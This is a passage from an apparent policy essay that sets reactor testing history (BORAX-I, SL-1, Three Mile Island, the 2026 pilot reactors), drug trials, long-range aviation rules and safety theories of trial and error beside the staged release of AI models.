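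At these rates, the longer flights were safer than the shorter ones. The chance that the remaining engine stops is about 1 in 10,000 during a two-hour diversion at the first rate, and about 1 in 17,000 during a three-hour diversion at the second. Both figures assume that the engines fail independently, the same assumption that made the pump calculation wrong. In 1983, mechanics left oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet, and all three lost oil on the same flight. The crew restarted one and landed safely. US rules for these long flights now restrict the same mechanic from doing the same work on both engines.

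By 1995 the FAA was willing to approve the Boeing 777 for 180 minutes from its first day of airline service, on the strength of its design and an extensive test programme. Years of flying had shown which faults mattered, so Boeing could test for them in advance. Experience with earlier aircraft had made it possible to prove more before release. (Certification can still miss a fatal fault, as it did with the 737 MAX.)

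Drug regulators limit exposure more tightly because at first they know little about what a compound does in people. A US company sends its laboratory and animal results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and waits 30 days before starting the first human trial, and the FDA can stop the trial during that time. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people and looks mainly at safety and dosage. Phase 2 tests the drug on up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 enrols several hundred to several thousand, and the company then needs the FDA's approval to sell the drug. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 has only about a 26 per cent chance of appearing in a trial of 3,000, so the FDA continues to collect reports once the drug is on sale.

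### What differs from releasing an AI model

Power ascension, in which operators raise a new reactor's output in stages, can resemble an AI release that starts with a few testers and ends with the public. The operator of the Vogtle nuclear plant accepted a list of tests and their required results more than ten years before running them, but when OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, it said only that a partner's findings or signs of misuse might change its plan. A developer that decides what counts as a bad result after seeing the results can easily justify continuing the release.

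The NRC's role as an outside decision-maker makes less difference than it first appears, because Vogtle's operator judged its own results at each step after fuel loading, as OpenAI's staff judge theirs. But the NRC had approved the criteria and had inspectors on site.

The early steps also limit harm in a way that a small AI release may not. A new reactor running at 5 per cent power produces much less heat and builds up much less radioactive material than one that has run at full power, so its worst possible accident is smaller. A first drug trial can directly harm a few dozen people at most. Releasing an AI model to one per cent of its expected users makes harm less frequent, but if a single user could do something catastrophic with it, the worst outcome is as bad as in a full release. To match the reactor's low-power stage, a developer would have to restrict both who can use the model and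 what it can do, for instance by cutting its access to outside systems.

### What proof before operation misses

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania showed that a licensed plant could fail in ways its safety analysis had underestimated. On 28 March 1979, a fault stopped the normal water supply to the steam generators of Unit 2. The reactor shut down, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure but stuck open. A lamp in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Emergency pumps started as designed, but the operators cut their flow because a gauge reading led them to think the system had too much water. About half the core melted.

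Designers and regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, which calls for fast automatic action. A small leak develops over hours, during which operators can misread the plant's condition. In 1975, a major study for the NRC had estimated that small leaks contributed more to the risk than large breaks did. In September 1977, the same kind of valve that later stuck open at Three Mile Island stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut the emergency flow. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

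The accident also included a shared-cause failure. Three emergency pumps, two driven by electricity and one by steam, started when the normal water supply stopped. Their water had to pass through valves that workers had left shut, so none of it reached the steam generators for eight minutes. Investigators concluded that this delay did not decide the outcome, but it shows that using different kinds of pumps helps only if they don't all depend on the same valves.

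At Three Mile Island, the containment building kept in most of the radioactivity, and the average dose to people nearby was less than that from a chest X-ray. The list of accidents had failed, but containment worked because it did not depend on predicting the exact accident. Afterwards the NRC required better operator training and control rooms and put more inspectors at plants, and the industry set up an institute to share operating lessons. The near miss in Ohio had already shown the same problem before the accident.

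Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, was lost over Afghanistan with all 14 people on board, although the type had a safety case. The official review, whose findings ONR reproduces for its inspectors, found that staff at the aircraft's base did not know the original safety case existed, and that the full version was available from only one computer terminal, at the contractor's site. The review criticised safety cases written to argue that a system was safe instead of to look for reasons why it might not be. ONR now expects operators to disclose where they have used AI to write or analyse a safety case, since long documents have become much easier to produce.

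Delay costs money, and it can lead to deaths if the new plant would have replaced one that burns coal. It is harder to say how much of the delay the regulator causes. Watts Bar 2 took 45 years from first application to commercial operation, but TVA had stopped building for 22 of them. The NRC's *Issued Combined Licenses and Limited Work Authorizations for Vogtle* shows that Vogtle 3 received its licence just under four years after the application. The plant was not ready to load fuel until more than ten years after that.

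The US government now wants faster licensing decisions. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations, and in July 2026 the agency proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). New hearing rules set a usual schedule of 18 months for the most complex contested cases (National Law Review, 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*). Another NRC rule lets applicants rely on earlier Energy Department or military approvals of demonstration reactors, which could include reactors from the government's new pilot programme.

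FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that supporters of the rule called traditional licensing slow and expensive, while opponents feared that companies could bypass independent civilian oversight. The NRC replied that it would still review every application itself and that its safety requirements had not changed. But the agency has lost many experienced staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that interns and fellows would replace them, and that the remaining workforce might eventually "be asked to do more than they have ability".

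## Did the nuclear industry first learn by building and testing reactors?

American engineers in the 1950s learned about reactors by building them and sometimes by destroying them. Much of this work took place at the National Reactor Testing Station, which the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) set aside in the Idaho desert in 1949. An AI developer defending gradual release could fairly cite this work as a precedent, but the Idaho engineers ran their most dangerous test from half a mile away. The station's fatal reactor accident happened during routine maintenance, on a reactor whose staff had tolerated its faults for more than a year.

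### The tests in Idaho

Many engineers worried that boiling water inside a reactor would make its power unstable, but Samuel Untermyer, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, thought it could make a reactor safer. The chain reaction in this type of reactor depends on neutrons slowed by water. If the power surged, steam would push water out of the core and the reaction would die away without action by operators or automatic controls. According to the official history from Idaho National Laboratory (2024), which now occupies the test site, the only way to prove this was to try it.

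Argonne built the BORAX-I reactor in 1953 to test what happens when a reactor's power surges. A reactor's control rods absorb neutrons, so pulling one out lets the reaction grow. The team held the reactor at about one watt, then used springs to shoot one rod out of the core. Dietrich, in *Experimental Investigation of the Self-Limitation of Power During Reactivity Transients*, describes how they made the surges sharper in steps, each of which looked safe based on earlier results. Steam stopped every surge. The most violent ones threw water about 30 feet into the air and bent the fuel plates, which stayed well below their melting point.

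By 1954 Argonne was ready to replace BORAX-I, and Untermyer wanted to show that a boiling-water reactor could be pushed too far. According to Idaho National Laboratory, he got permission for a final, destructive test. The team fitted a stronger central rod and predicted that the surge would release 80 megawatt-seconds of energy and melt about 4 per cent of the fuel plates. The surge on 22 July released about 135 megawatt-seconds and melted most of the core. The explosion burst the steel tank and threw the control rod mechanism, which weighed about a ton, some 30 feet into the air.

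Dietrich blamed the wrong prediction on extrapolating from very little data. When he included the milder 1954 tests, the energy of the final surge lay roughly on the same line as theirs. The energy had grown fairly smoothly, but the damage had jumped from bent plates to an explosion. Idaho National Laboratory notes that engineers later called this the threshold effect.

The AEC built a series of reactors called SPERT to study power surges, including the range that BORAX-I had skipped. Engineers measure the sharpness of a surge by its period, the time in which the power multiplies by about 2.7. Surges with periods down to about 8 milliseconds did little more than distort SPERT's fuel plates, whereas BORAX-I had blown up at 2.6 milliseconds. *SPERT I Destructive Test Program Safety Analysis Report* (Spano and Miller, 1962) analysed the dangers before the operators tried shorter periods. That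 November, in a test with a period of 3.2 milliseconds, the power rose and fell much as expected, and the reactor shut itself down as Untermyer's theory predicted. About 15 milliseconds later, molten fuel reacted violently with the water and a steam explosion wrecked the core.

The partial meltdown of Experimental Breeder Reactor I (EBR-I) also began as a test. Argonne had built EBR-I to find out whether a reactor could make at least as much fuel as it used, and in 1951 it produced the first useful electricity from nuclear power. But its power tended to rise as the core warmed up, which is dangerous. To investigate, engineers cut off the coolant flow on 29 November 1955 and let the power climb. An operator then used a slow shutdown control instead of the fast one, and nearly half the core melted. Engineers later traced the rise in power to fuel rods that bent inwards as they heated, packing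 the fuel closer together. They fixed the problem in the next core by holding the rods firmly in place.

None of these tests seriously hurt anyone, even though the predictions were not always accurate. The BORAX-I team expected only slight melting, but it still kept everyone half a mile away and waited a day for a wind that would carry debris over empty desert. After the test, radiation at the control point fell from more than 400 milliroentgens an hour to less than one within five minutes. Two hours later the wind reversed, and air monitors at the station's central buildings registered about five times the normal level before the readings fell back.

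The reactors' small cores also limited the danger. The final BORAX-I surge released about as much energy as a large commercial reactor produces in a twentieth of a second, so it created little radioactive material. An AI developer that releases a model to the public has no equivalent of the empty half-mile.

### The SL-1 accident

Stationary Low-Power Reactor Number One (SL-1) was a prototype for supplying heat and electricity to remote military bases. Argonne designed it, and the army's crews ran it under a contractor, Combustion Engineering. The core held 40 fuel assemblies and five control rods, and its design power was 3 megawatts of heat. The Atomic Energy Commission's *SL-1 Accident* (1961), the official investigation report, gives this account of the shutdown and its end:

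1. **23 December 1960.** The operators shut the reactor down for twelve days of maintenance.
2. **Early on 3 January 1961.** A crew removed the mechanisms that drove the control rods, so that others could reach the core.
3. **The day shift.** Workers placed 44 cobalt measuring devices between the fuel plates.
4. **4 p.m.** Three servicemen took over: a shift supervisor, an operator-mechanic and a trainee. They had to put the rod mechanisms back, which meant lifting the rods by hand from the top of the reactor.
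5. **About 9 p.m.** The reactor exploded. An alarm reached the fire station at 9:01.

Firefighters encountered high radiation before they reached the reactor room. Inside, rescuers found two of the men near the reactor. One was still alive, and they brought him out at about 11 p.m., but he soon died of a head wound. The explosion had killed the other two men instantly.

In May 1961 the investigators thought a large, rapid movement of the central control rod had most likely started the surge, but they were not certain. General Electric then took the reactor apart. Its *Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation, May 1961 Thru July 1962* describes finding that rod jammed 20 inches above its normal position. The company's engineers also built a mock-up and had men of different strengths try to lift a rod of the same weight. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The SL-1 Reactor*, they concluded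 that only withdrawal by hand fitted the evidence. Atomic Insights' *Accident Consequences* gives the peak power as nearly 20,000 megawatts, in a pulse that lasted about four milliseconds.

Nobody knows why one of the men raised the rod so far. The chairman of the investigation board suggested that the rod might have stuck and then come free while someone was pulling hard. The training procedure prohibited crews from raising a rod more than four inches but gave no reason.

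The reactor building was not leak-tight, and the explosion released about 80 curies of radioactive iodine, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *SL-1 Accident Briefing Report*. Officials considered this minor because the site was remote. A large commercial reactor contains roughly 80 million curies of the same iodine, so an industry that wanted plants near cities could not keep learning from accidents like this one.

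### Why one rod was enough

A chain reaction holds steady when each generation of neutrons produces another of the same size. Most neutrons appear the instant an atom splits, but in uranium fuel about 0.7 per cent appear later, over seconds or minutes. A reactor normally needs these late neutrons to keep going, which makes its power change slowly enough for people and machines to respond.

The excess of each generation over the last is called reactivity. If it exceeds 0.7 per cent, the neutrons that appear immediately can sustain the growth by themselves. Engineers call this prompt criticality. The period of the surge is then roughly:

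period = neutron lifetime ÷ (reactivity − late share)

In BORAX-I a neutron lasted about 65 millionths of a second, and Dietrich's figures imply a reactivity of about 3.3 per cent at the decisive moment. The formula gives a period, the time the power takes to grow by a factor of e, of 0.000065 ÷ (0.033 − 0.007), or 2.5 milliseconds, close to the 2.6 he measured. At that rate the power climbs from one watt to ten billion watts in about 60 milliseconds. The other rods took about a second to drop into the core, so the steam and the destruction of the core had to end the surge.

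SL-1's central rod had a strong effect on the reaction because it sat where neutrons were densest, in a small core with only four other rods. The investigators estimated that the reactor, with every rod inserted, was 2 to 3 per cent short of a self-sustaining reaction. Raising the central rod about 17 inches was enough to use up that margin. They calculated that to cause a surge of the estimated size, the rod had to rise another six to eight inches at about 24 inches per second. That takes a quarter to a third of a second, too little time for a man pulling on the rod to notice that anything was wrong.

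According to Idaho National Laboratory, AEC commissioner Robert Wilson told Congress after the accident that future reactors would be designed so that moving a single rod could not start them up. Suppose that all the rods together hold a core 6 per cent below a self-sustaining reaction, and that the strongest rod accounts for 4 of those 6 percentage points. Pulling that rod out completely would still leave the core 2 per cent short. A reactor designed this way stays shut down even if someone lifts one rod past the four-inch limit.

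SL-1 had broken this rule since its first startup, and two AEC safety reviews had approved the design before then. Argonne, which designed SL-1, had destroyed BORAX-I in 1954 by ejecting one central rod. That experiment produced the right knowledge, but the maintenance crew, who most needed it, were given only a number and not the reason for it.

### Warnings before the accident

SL-1's designers had attached thin strips containing boron to the fuel. Boron absorbs neutrons, and it was meant to burn away along with the fuel, keeping the two roughly in balance. Instead the strips bent and flaked off, and the core became more reactive than planned. The control rods also began to stick.

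| Warning sign | What staff observed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Lost boron | Bent strips in 1959; large pieces missing by August 1960; about 18 per cent gone, on a rough estimate | Ended fuel inspections because handling knocked off more boron; added neutron-absorbing cadmium in November 1960 |
| Sticking rods | More frequent trouble in late 1960; three of five rods failed to drop properly on 23 December | Moved the rods regularly to free them; repeated drop tests that a rod had failed |
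| Requests for more power | Reviewers had approved 3 megawatts | The AEC's Idaho office refused 8.5 but allowed 4.7, which it did not consider a significant change |
| No contractor staff on routine night shifts | Contractor suggested assigning its own supervisors regularly and asked for written confirmation of the existing arrangement | The AEC chose not to change it and had not answered the letter by the time of the accident |

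Each response had a reason. Staff thought the rods were sticking mainly because of dirty seals, a familiar problem, and moving the rods did seem to help. The cadmium was meant to restore the safety margin. But few people saw all the warnings together. AEC headquarters knew about the boron loss but did not class it as serious, and the contractor's project manager testified that he knew of no significant trouble with the rods. Nobody asked for an independent safety review after the reactor's first period of operation.

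The Atomic Energy Commission investigators judged that a prudent operator would have stopped running the reactor until it had analysed the known faults, but they did not claim that the loss of boron or the sticking rods had caused the accident. The central rod had dropped cleanly on 23 December, and the design would have allowed the same surge with all the boron in place, though someone would have had to lift the rod further.

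The BORAX-I team tested a specific question in an empty desert after writing down a prediction, and Dietrich published how wrong the prediction was. SL-1 also stood at a test station, but its case was drift rather than learning. Nobody was testing how much boron the core could lose, and the staff stopped the inspections that were finding boron missing. They had a standard for how fast control rods should drop, but when a rod failed they could repeat the test until it passed. The people exposed to the risk stood on top of the reactor. EBR-I is less clear-cut, because its operators were running a deliberate test but had not meant to melt the core. They did investigate the fault and correct it in the next core.

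### From test station to licensing

The United States already required safety reviews of licensed reactors before the SL-1 accident. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors if the AEC licensed them, and the agency had to review and inspect every licensed plant. The AEC owned SL-1 itself, so no law required the same scrutiny of it. For some years, the country expected proof of safety before commercial reactors operated but had a looser system for many experimental ones.

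Experiments continued to supply evidence for licensing. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, emergency cooling water did not reach a model reactor core as it was expected to. The results contributed to a long public dispute over whether commercial plants could survive a broken pipe. Critics accused the AEC of playing down its own experts' doubts because it was also responsible for promoting nuclear power. In 1973, the AEC adopted the 2,200-degree limit on fuel temperature that US rules still use.

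Congress separated regulation from reactor development in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The NRC took over regulation in January 1975, and a new research agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, took over reactor development. Officials who judged a commercial reactor's safety were no longer also responsible for making it succeed, though the split could not guarantee good decisions, as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island showed.

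### Building first again

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to get at least three advanced reactors critical, meaning that each could sustain a chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. As Rigzone's *4 US Advanced Nuclear Reactors Successfully Demonstrated, DOE Says* (2026) reports, the order also called for a pilot programme outside the national laboratories and faster environmental reviews. The department chose an initial 11 projects that August. POWER's *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026) gives the results:

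| Reactor | Developer | Critical in 2026 | Site | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | 4 June | Idaho National Laboratory | Pilot programme |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | 18 June | Emery County, Utah | Pilot programme |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | 30 June | Idaho National Laboratory | Separate department initiative |
| Aalo-X test reactor | Aalo Atomics | 4 July | Idaho National Laboratory | Pilot programme |

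The pilot programme therefore met its target exactly, on the last day, and the department counted four successes by including Unity. The Department of Energy (2026) described Aalo's test as a "zero-power" demonstration, meaning that the chain reaction sustained itself while producing almost no heat. Valar went further, raising Ward 250's power from 23 June and using the reactor to power a computer chip on 1 July, according to the newsletter writer genathekernel (2026) in *The Race to Criticality*.

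The Energy Department, not the NRC, authorised these reactors. According to POWER's *Valar Atomic's Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026), the department approved a preliminary safety analysis for Valar's project in February 2026 and the final version on 23 April. The next step was a review of whether the operator was ready to start. The first chain reaction came about four months after the preliminary approval. That speed does not necessarily mean the review was careless, because a smaller hazard should require less review, and Ward 250's initial test power was 100 kilowatts of heat, about one 34,000th of a Vogtle reactor's.

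Supporters see the results as proof that the country can build reactors quickly again. Aalo's president, Yasir Arafat, said the hardest problem had never been the physics and that the United States "simply forgot how to build". His company went from breaking ground to a chain reaction in about eight months. He told POWER that Aalo's test reactor would show whether the company could build quickly, make parts in a factory, obtain fuel repeatedly and set up an operating organisation.

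These are useful things to know, but the BORAX-I team wanted to know how a reactor behaves when something goes wrong. Aalo says the test also validated its reactor physics and control systems, but a zero-power test can do that only for a cold core. EBR-I's fuel rods bent inwards because they got hot, so a test like Aalo's would not have revealed that fault. Aalo plans to test its cooling system and then a reactor at full power. Valar itself distinguishes proving the physics from proving the engineering.

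In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue against the wider push to speed up nuclear power for AI data centres. The paper was written for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, seven months before the first pilot reactor started, and it mentions the pilot programme only in a footnote, as a source of pressure on regulators. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that political deadlines and a less independent NRC will lead officials to accept more risk to the public. They also warn that AI companies have invested in the nuclear suppliers they hope to buy from, and that using language models to write licensing documents defeats the documents' purpose, which is to make engineers reason about a plant's safety.

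Guerra and Khlaaf called it optimistic to expect advanced reactors by 2028, noting that only five small modular reactors were operating after decades of work. The 2026 tests weaken that objection a little by showing that companies can build and start small reactors within months. But a plant selling electricity has to run hot for years, and none of the four reactors tested has done so.

The criticism about independence is harder to answer. The Energy Department had a presidential deadline and also decided whether each reactor was safe enough to start, which resembles the arrangement Congress ended for commercial plants in 1974. Eight of the first 11 projects missed the deadline, which could mean that the department held some of them back or only that the companies weren't ready. A better test of its independence would be a case in which a developer was ready to start and the department refused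 because of a safety problem, knowing it might miss the deadline as a result.

Aalo still needs the NRC's permission for its commercial plant. The NRC's new rule lets applicants cite earlier Energy Department approvals. If NRC reviewers rely heavily on those approvals, the department's deadline could influence commercial licensing.

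## When do safety theorists accept learning by trial and error?

The BORAX-I team learned a great deal by deliberately destroying a reactor, but nobody would run a commercial plant that way. Most dangerous work falls somewhere between a desert experiment and a licensed power station, and social scientists have argued since the late 1970s about how much of it people can safely learn by trial and error. Some think that avoiding risk makes a society less safe, while others expect certain technologies to produce disasters however hard people try to learn. They disagree less about the conditions that make trial and error work.

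### What the Berkeley group saw

In 1984 three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began the studies that introduced the idea of the high-reliability organisation. Their subjects included nuclear power stations, electricity networks, air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*.

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes two aircraft carriers whose crews made very few serious mistakes under conditions that looked unsafe. Almost the whole crew changed every forty months, many sailors were about twenty, and probably nobody in the Navy knew every task involved in flight operations.

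When a jet lands on a carrier, it catches a cable that stops it. The crew must set four machines for the aircraft's weight. If the setting is too heavy, the cable can tear out the aircraft's hook, and if it is too light, the aircraft can roll off the deck into the sea. Separate teams set the machines by hand, and up to a dozen people around the ship listen for anything that sounds wrong. By April 1987 the *Enterprise* had completed 250,000 of these landings, which took about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. Veterans thought that six or seven serious setting errors had occurred across the whole fleet in twenty years.

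Crews reached this standard in stages. After a refit, a crew spent weeks learning to handle single aircraft, then many more weeks practising with an increasingly crowded deck. The Navy cut this training by two weeks on one ship to save money, and the crew had to finish it during a difficult exercise. The researchers saw greater risks to people and equipment.

The Navy's written rules were a "book of historical errors" that covered what to avoid but gave little guidance on how to do the job well. Sailors learned that on board from more experienced colleagues. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to stop flights at a sign of danger, and nobody punished a sailor for a false alarm.

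In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini developed the theory, arguing that some organisations cannot use trial and error for their worst hazards because a single error might end the enterprise. An air traffic service can't find out by experiment how close together two airliners may safely fly. Such organisations study the worst errors in advance, rehearse their responses, and treat small errors as warnings. In air traffic control, the group saw colleagues gather around a busy controller's screen to help spot conflicts, when skill counted for more than rank. At the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, staff kept revising the thousands of written procedures they worked from.

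Some arithmetic supports the distinction. If each trial carries a one per cent chance of a disaster that ends the enterprise, and nothing learned along the way reduces that chance, the enterprise has only about a 60 per cent chance of surviving fifty trials. If the disaster does happen, the enterprise can't use what it learned from it.

The carriers' record has two weaknesses as evidence for safe learning. First, the Navy had already learned many of its lessons through accidents. According to Flight Safety Australia, it lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. Some of that drop must be due to better aircraft and less flying, but the early losses came while crews were learning to operate jets at sea, without manuals on how to fit the new equipment into their routines. Rochlin and colleagues expected the Soviet navy, then fitting out its first large nuclear carrier, to lose lives as it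 learned.

Second, the group chose organisations that already seemed to be succeeding. The opening chapter of *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on this research, adds that the units they studied did not necessarily represent their larger organisations. The Navy also kept no record of errors in settings that somebody corrected in time, so the researchers could not count these near misses.

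### Wildavsky's case for taking risks

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, also at Berkeley, was much more willing to let people make mistakes. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter dated four days after the Three Mile Island accident began, he attacked the demand that nobody try anything new without a guarantee against error. He wrote that the steam engine would never have passed such a test.

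He argued mainly that possible harms are endless, so ruling them out one by one uses up money and effort that people will need for the harms that do happen. He preferred to guard against only the most likely or most dangerous harms and to rely on variety for the rest. For energy, that meant having many sources, and he would have wanted to limit nuclear power if it had looked likely to dominate.

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky turned this into a general theory. He contrasted resilience, which for him included coming out of trouble better prepared, with anticipation, which means preventing a harm before it occurs. A trial without any prior guarantee can reveal a danger that no analyst had listed. It can also reveal a benefit, which a ban would hide for good. Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, reviewed the book and set out when Wildavsky would choose each strategy:

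| | People know what to do about the danger | People don't know what to do |
|---|---|---|
| They can predict it | Anticipation | Mostly resilience |
| They cannot predict it | Mostly resilience | Resilience |

A hospital that expects influenza every winter and has a vaccine should vaccinate its staff in advance. To handle a disease nobody has seen before, it needs spare beds and people who can adapt quickly.

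This scheme leaves out the size of the harm, but Wildavsky did take it into account. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) accepted that people must anticipate difficulties from which they could not recover, where the slightest error might spread through the system and cause a catastrophe. The disagreement is therefore over how many technologies fall under this exception to learning by trial and error.

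Wildavsky also held that a system stays stable only if its parts take risks. A restaurant that poisons its customers may have to close, but other restaurants learn from its mistake and the city still has places to eat. This works as long as the failure stays in one part. Short points out that backups protect a system only when they fail independently, and the identical pumps in a nuclear plant lacked that independence. If a thousand companies build products on one AI model, a fault in that model can affect all of them at once.

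Short had two further objections that bear on AI companies. Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society, which leaves out the people harmed by others' errors. He also assumed that firms' short-term interests would favour trial and error that improves safety, and Short thought that evidence had seldom supported this. A firm that loses money by admitting a mistake has a reason to hide the errors its trials reveal.

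Not knowing much about a threat is not automatically a reason to prefer resilience, either. In *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, Baum (2015) found resilience and conventional risk analysis about equally suitable for such threats.

### Protect first, then test

Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse wanted to know why the United States had avoided disaster with technologies such as nuclear power and toxic chemicals. Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, agree with Wildavsky that people need trial and error to handle complex problems. But they give four reasons why it can fail with environmental hazards:

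- A trial may expose the whole planet.
- The damage may be irreversible, as when a species dies out.
- The evidence may arrive too late. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate.
- There may be too many hazards to watch. American companies were using more than 60,000 chemicals.

They found that regulators had often followed a more sensible strategy than critics believed. In this strategy, regulators first assume that the worst might happen and put protections in place to limit the damage. They then test the uncertain points deliberately instead of waiting for experience to settle them. They also have to decide which risks deserve attention first, and keep learning from errors as they appear.

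Research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists join genetic material from different organisms, followed this order. In the mid-1970s, scientists paused some experiments because they feared creating new epidemic diseases. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued rules requiring secure laboratories and weakened bacteria for the riskier work. Researchers then tested the fear directly by putting DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and checking whether the bacteria infected mice. The results were reassuring, and the institutes relaxed the rules in steps. By 1988, Morone and Woodhouse judged that the evidence had moved the burden of proof from the scientists to the critics, though they noted new risks as the work left the laboratory.

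Morone and Woodhouse allowed that the good record they set out to explain might have been luck, or that some harm had yet to appear. Their approach also depends on having a worst case in mind. The DNA researchers could name the disease they feared and choose a laboratory to contain it, but the developer of a general-purpose AI model may have to guess at the worst case before protecting against it.

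### Learning from work that goes right

Resilience engineering, a school that grew up in the 2000s around Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, looks for lessons in ordinary work. In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), Hollnagel observed that if something goes wrong once in 10,000 times, it goes right the other 9,999. Investigators who study only the failure see very little of how the work gets done, and they may miss the small adjustments workers make every day to keep it safe, because written procedures seldom mention them. Watching ordinary work lets people learn from these adjustments before anyone gets hurt.

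In *Resilience and the Ability to Anticipate*, Woods argues that a resilient system keeps checking whether its capacity to adapt is enough for the demands ahead. If people miss signs that this capacity is shrinking, the system can collapse suddenly. A company whose engineers fix every fault by working through the night may have a good record but nobody free to deal with two faults at once. The carriers guarded against this by running some units below capacity, so they could take over if another failed.

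Hollnagel's method would suit an AI developer, because almost all of the developer's evidence comes from uses that went right. But people can also conclude from success that a precaution was unnecessary. A later section covers work by Jens Rasmussen, Diane Vaughan and Sidney Dekker on how organisations gradually become unsafe this way.

### Why organisations may learn badly

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that any organisation could make certain technologies safe by learning from experience. These technologies are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that operators neither expect nor understand at the time, as with the valve and the misleading lamp at Three Mile Island. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another too quickly for anyone to stop and think. Perrow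 argued that small failures in a system with both properties will sooner or later combine into a large one. Learning from the last accident gives limited protection, since the next will probably involve a new combination. Adding safety devices may even make matters worse, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

Perrow also thought such systems needed two kinds of management at once. Complexity requires people on the spot to use their judgement, while tight coupling requires everyone to follow a central authority's orders immediately. The Berkeley group replied that carriers managed both, since officers kept their rank but a junior sailor could stop flight operations. That is a good answer for carriers, but the success of a few organisations doesn't show that others would manage it too.

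Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons but keep and improve aviation and chemical plants.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many close calls in the archives, even though the absence of an accidental nuclear war had seemed to favour the optimists. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. Because of a wiring error at Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm there signalled fighters with nuclear weapons to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

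Sagan gave four reasons why organisations learn less from such events than they should:

- The causes are often unclear, so people can read the event in the way that suits them.
- Leaders protect themselves by blaming operators.
- Operators who expect blame leave things out of their reports.
- Secrecy keeps one unit from hearing about another's mistakes.

The Navy reduced the fear of blame by letting sailors halt flying without penalty. Yet its missing records of corrected errors fit Sagan's argument, even if nobody meant to hide anything. Commercial AI developers have similar reasons for secrecy, since a full account of a near miss may help competitors and give lawyers evidence.

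Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticise both normal accident theory and high reliability theory in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. One of their objections is that reliability and safety are different properties. A system can be dangerous even when every part does its job consistently. An AI model that always follows instructions is reliable, but it will also follow harmful ones. A developer that learned only to make its model more consistent could therefore fail to make it safer.

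### Conditions for a defensible trial

These writers wouldn't all sign the same document, but their arguments point to five conditions under which trial and error is defensible:

1. **The errors are small.** The worst plausible outcome, and not just the usual one, leaves people able to recover.
2. **Someone sees them quickly.** Harm builds up until somebody notices. A fault that harms ten people a day will harm fifty if engineers find and fix it in five days, and more than 3,600 if they take a year.
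3. **Someone can correct them.** The person who notices the error has the means to stop it and the authority to use them.
4. **People report them honestly.** The report reaches whoever can change the next trial, and telling the truth doesn't ruin the person who sends it.
5. **They are informative about the next trial.** The next system has to be similar enough for the lesson to apply.

The first condition, that errors are small, matters most. An organisation can tolerate slow detection of small errors for a while, but quick detection can't make up for an error that kills thousands of people at once. It is easy to overestimate how well the last condition is met, because lessons from mild trials may not hold for a harsher one, as BORAX-I's engineers found. Honest reports are also not enough if they stay scattered, as they did at SL-1.

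The list covers whether an organisation can learn from a trial, but not whether the trial is fair, which was Short's concern. Errors can be small, visible and useful to a company while repeatedly harming the same group of outsiders.

### How far the comparison reaches AI developers

Several writers have applied these theories to AI. In *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018), Matthijs Maas used Perrow's argument to warn that even narrow AI applications often belong to opaque, tightly coupled networks, where failures can spread before anyone detects or contains them. Thomas Dietterich drew on the high-reliability school in *Robust artificial intelligence and robust human organizations* (2019). He argued that in high-risk uses the people and the AI system must together work as a high-reliability organisation, and that organisations that can't maintain high reliability should not deploy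 the technology. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, applied both schools to AI companies. It recommended staged releases, but also recommended that companies give positive evidence of safety before going ahead.

A carrier's training period resembles iterative deployment in that the crew starts with a few aircraft, adds more as it improves and keeps changing its routines. But the crew knows what a good landing looks like and sees a bad one within seconds, while a developer may never learn that its model gave someone harmful advice. The crew also learns a lot from a million settings because the machines stay nearly the same. The next AI model may behave differently, so the developer's position is closer to the Navy's when jets arrived in the 1950s. Sailors are trained for the deck and work under one command, whereas the public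 gets no training and may include people who are trying to cause harm.

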